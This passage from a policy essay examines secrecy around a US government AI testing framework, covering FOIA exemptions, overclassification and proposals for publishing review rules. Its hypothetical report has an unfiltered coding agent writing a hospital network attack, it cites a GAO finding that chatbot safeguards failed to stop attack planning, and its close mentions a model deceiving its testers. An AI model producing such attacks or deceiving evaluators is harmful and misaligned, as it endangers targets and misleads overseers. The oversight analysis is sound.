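- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority
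- 28 records, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November, so the case was apparently still undecided.

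One of the government's reasons for withholding the framework is Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers only information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. This is surprising because the White House had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified some or all of it since then, which the order on classification allows even after someone has requested the information. The August description may also have been careless, or the exemption may not apply.

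The framework would pass the ownership test because the government wrote it. Showing that disclosure would cause damage is harder. Three companies reviewed a draft, and others attended briefings on the finished version. If uncleared staff at these companies have read much the same text, the government will find it harder to explain why letting a journalist read it would harm the country.

The government also cited Exemption 5, which protects presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. The protection for deliberation doesn't normally cover a final policy, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told the Daily Signal that decisions like this were "textbook public records". A court could still accept one of the other grounds. The government said it had drawn the trusted partners' names from confidential customer lists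 that companies had submitted. That is a better reason for withholding them, since a customer list is a classic trade secret.

A successful lawsuit might let outsiders check whether the government followed its own procedure, which they can't do now, but it would not reveal how any model performed.

### Overclassification and the ban on hiding wrongdoing

The order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Supporters of secrecy can argue that this rule, if obeyed, would stop officials from hiding the record of a broken safety promise. In practice the rule is a weak protection, because officials can classify far too much without meaning to hide anything.

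In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, Congress found that excessive classification hinders information sharing, raises the cost of security and needlessly limits public access. The Act required agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to examine how well officials followed classification rules. In 2013, the Defense Department's inspector general reported finding some overclassification but did not believe this had concealed wrongdoing or prevented embarrassment.

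Erwin Griswold had a harsher view. As Solicitor General, he argued in 1971 that the courts should stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that people who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassing the government. The inspector general and Griswold may both be partly right, since a reviewer can spot a wrong marking much more easily than a bad motive.

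If the inspector general was right, the ban on hiding wrongdoing misses most overclassification. Suppose a 40-page report contains one dangerous transcript and a finding that a developer broke a promise. Marking every page Secret takes an official a minute, while separating the safe paragraphs takes a day and risks releasing something dangerous. An official who marks every page out of caution or laziness, rather than dishonesty, hasn't broken the ban, even though the finding about the developer becomes Secret too.

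The order requires each portion of a document to be marked separately, which should help, but outsiders have few ways to enforce this. They can't use the order's challenge procedure, and judges in freedom of information cases usually defer to an agency's view of what would harm national security. A needless restriction can last for years, as the secrecy order on Conductron's radar-absorbing tile did, and most AI models would be obsolete well before such a restriction ended.

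### Publishing the rules and classifying the dangerous detail

As a middle course, De Mooy proposes that classification protect particular technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a similar distinction, telling the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

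Export control provides a model for deciding what to classify. For decades, its published rules set thresholds for encryption, such as key length in bits, and for computing hardware, such as processing speed. A company could compare its product with these thresholds to see whether it needed a licence. It didn't need to know how the government assessed the product or how well American spies could break the encryption, both of which remained classified.

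For AI, De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret. An agency might announce, for example, that it reviews any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer could then run its own tests and make a reasonable guess about whether its model would be reviewed, while rivals and attackers would gain nothing from the announcement.

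The comparison with encryption is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of a key and knows it before the product exists. Developers can only guess exactly what a model can do until they test it, and even then two good teams may get different answers. The government could instead set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which developers know before training starts. An earlier American rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵.

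Computing power is a poor measure of danger, however. De Mooy notes that developers can arrange training to stay under the limit, and that better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. Cheap further training after the main run can also add abilities. De Mooy would therefore use a published computing limit only to decide which models to examine more closely, and would combine it with tests of dangerous abilities, incident reports and other checks. A developer would know in advance whether to expect a review, but not whether its model would pass.

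The proposal would also set a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons from which the government could remove only narrow security details. The developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

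Rasser proposes a law with similar duties, under which an independent agency would produce public and classified risk assessments and be required to publish unclassified findings. A later administration would find it harder to abandon a law than a policy. But the agency would need staff who could write a public and a classified version of each report, and the present testing centre has only roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser.

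Publishing outcomes carries some risk. If the government announced that it had restricted a model for its cyber abilities, a foreign state would learn that the model was worth stealing. This hardly matters for a model already on the market, because customers would see that it was gone. But for an undisclosed internal model, the announcement might be the first sign that it existed, so delaying publication would be sensible.

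### Research centres with cleared staff

Publishing the rules would not show whether the NSA had applied them correctly. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government under special contracts.

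The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff who work with the agencies that run the classified process. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Under Liu's plan, a centre would assess and the government would keep the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what the partners do, so that a water company, for example, could see whether it qualified.

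The plan would probably catch technical errors that the NSA alone would miss. Its weakness is that the centres are more independent of the companies than of the government. They would work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might be reluctant to embarrass an important customer. Outsiders would still see none of the evidence. At most, they could learn whether a second group of experts had agreed, if someone published that.

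De Mooy's proposal would let a researcher confirm that a review ended on time and that its stated reason matched the published standard, but the researcher would have to trust that the tests were sound. Liu's proposal would give better grounds for that trust to the researcher, who could also use NIST's criteria to ask why a particular company had become a trusted partner. Outsiders could verify nothing from the America First Policy Institute's reports, although cleared officials would know much more.

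### One report handled in three ways

Suppose a developer promised to run a filter on every conversation with its coding agent to catch requests for cyberattacks. A tester then finds that the developer switched the filter off for business customers for ten weeks because it slowed the product down. The tester's report gives the dates and names the manager who approved the change. It also includes a transcript in which the unfiltered agent writes a working attack on a hospital's network equipment.

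If a government agency wrote the report, officials could classify all of it, whether or not they should. If a firm hired by the developer wrote it, the developer could keep it as a confidential company document. An agency could also publish the finding about the filter and put the transcript in a classified annex. The table shows what four readers would normally learn.

| Reader | Fully classified | Company confidential | Split report |
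|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Everything, if it has cleared staff who need to know; hard to use in open court | Only what the company provides or the law compels | The broken promise from the public part, and the transcript through cleared staff |
| Rival developer | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | That the filter was off and for how long, but not how it works |
| Congress | The finding in a secret briefing, which members normally can't discuss in public | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it or a committee demands it | The finding in public, and the transcript in private |
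| Public | Nothing, perhaps not even that the report exists | What the company chooses to announce | Which promise the company broke, for how long, and whether it has fixed the problem |

Full classification protects the transcript well but also hides the company's failure from its customers. The hospital could go on using a product whose maker had broken a promise about security. A senator who had read the report could press the agency in private but could not warn the hospital. Company confidentiality might protect the transcript less well, and it would let the company decide whether anyone heard about its failure.

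The split report gives most readers what they need, because the public can understand that the filter was off without reading the attack. The Huawei reports worked this way, and a November 2026 report on chatbots by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, was similar. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. Readers learned which products had failed without needing the plans.

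If the report appears while the filter is off, attackers can learn from its public part where to attack. The agency should give the company a short, fixed period to repair the fault and publish when that period ends. Without a deadline, a company could keep the finding secret by delaying the repair.

Someone also has to decide how to split the report between the public part and the annex. A cautious official might move the dates into the annex because they reveal when customers were exposed, and then the manager's approval because it explains the dates. The public part would then contain only a statement that the testers had discussed some concerns with the developer. A second cleared reader, such as one of Liu's research centres, could compare the two parts and state publicly whether the public one was a fair summary.

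### Where the sides disagree

How much safety evidence is hazardous is partly a factual question, but nobody seems to have measured it. Transcripts of successful cyberattacks and details of pathogens are plainly hazardous. Approval records, access logs and release dates mostly aren't, though a few might help an intruder choose a target. People who think mainly of capability tests will expect a public summary to leave out nearly everything important, while those who think of broken commitments will expect to publish most of the file. An agency could resolve some of this disagreement by having two teams separately mark the dangerous pages in the same hundred reports and publishing how many pages both teams marked.

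People also disagree about whether to trust summaries. An accurate summary can still mislead, for instance by stating that a filter stopped 98% of attacks but omitting that the other 2% were the most serious. Sceptics have reason to wonder who edits the testing centre's summaries, because the centre reports informally to a White House office. Requiring the same measures in every report would help, because a missing figure would then be obvious.

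The deepest disagreement is about the purpose of government review. If the purpose is national defence, the evidence has to reach the people who protect networks and track hostile states, most of whom can get clearances. If the purpose is to check whether companies keep their word, the evidence also has to reach customers, investors, legislators and courts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that, judging by what had leaked, the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. The complaint is reasonable if the framework is meant to make AI safe in general, but less so if it is meant only to warn the government about cyber weapons.

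A government could collect monthly secret reports on undisclosed models, as the America First Policy Institute wants, and also publish the rules and outcomes that De Mooy and Protect Democracy ask for. It would need separate tests for each. A model that deceives its testers, or one whose developer skips a promised check, might never cross a cyber threshold, so officials who measure only cyber ability would have no reason to record the deception or the skipped check.
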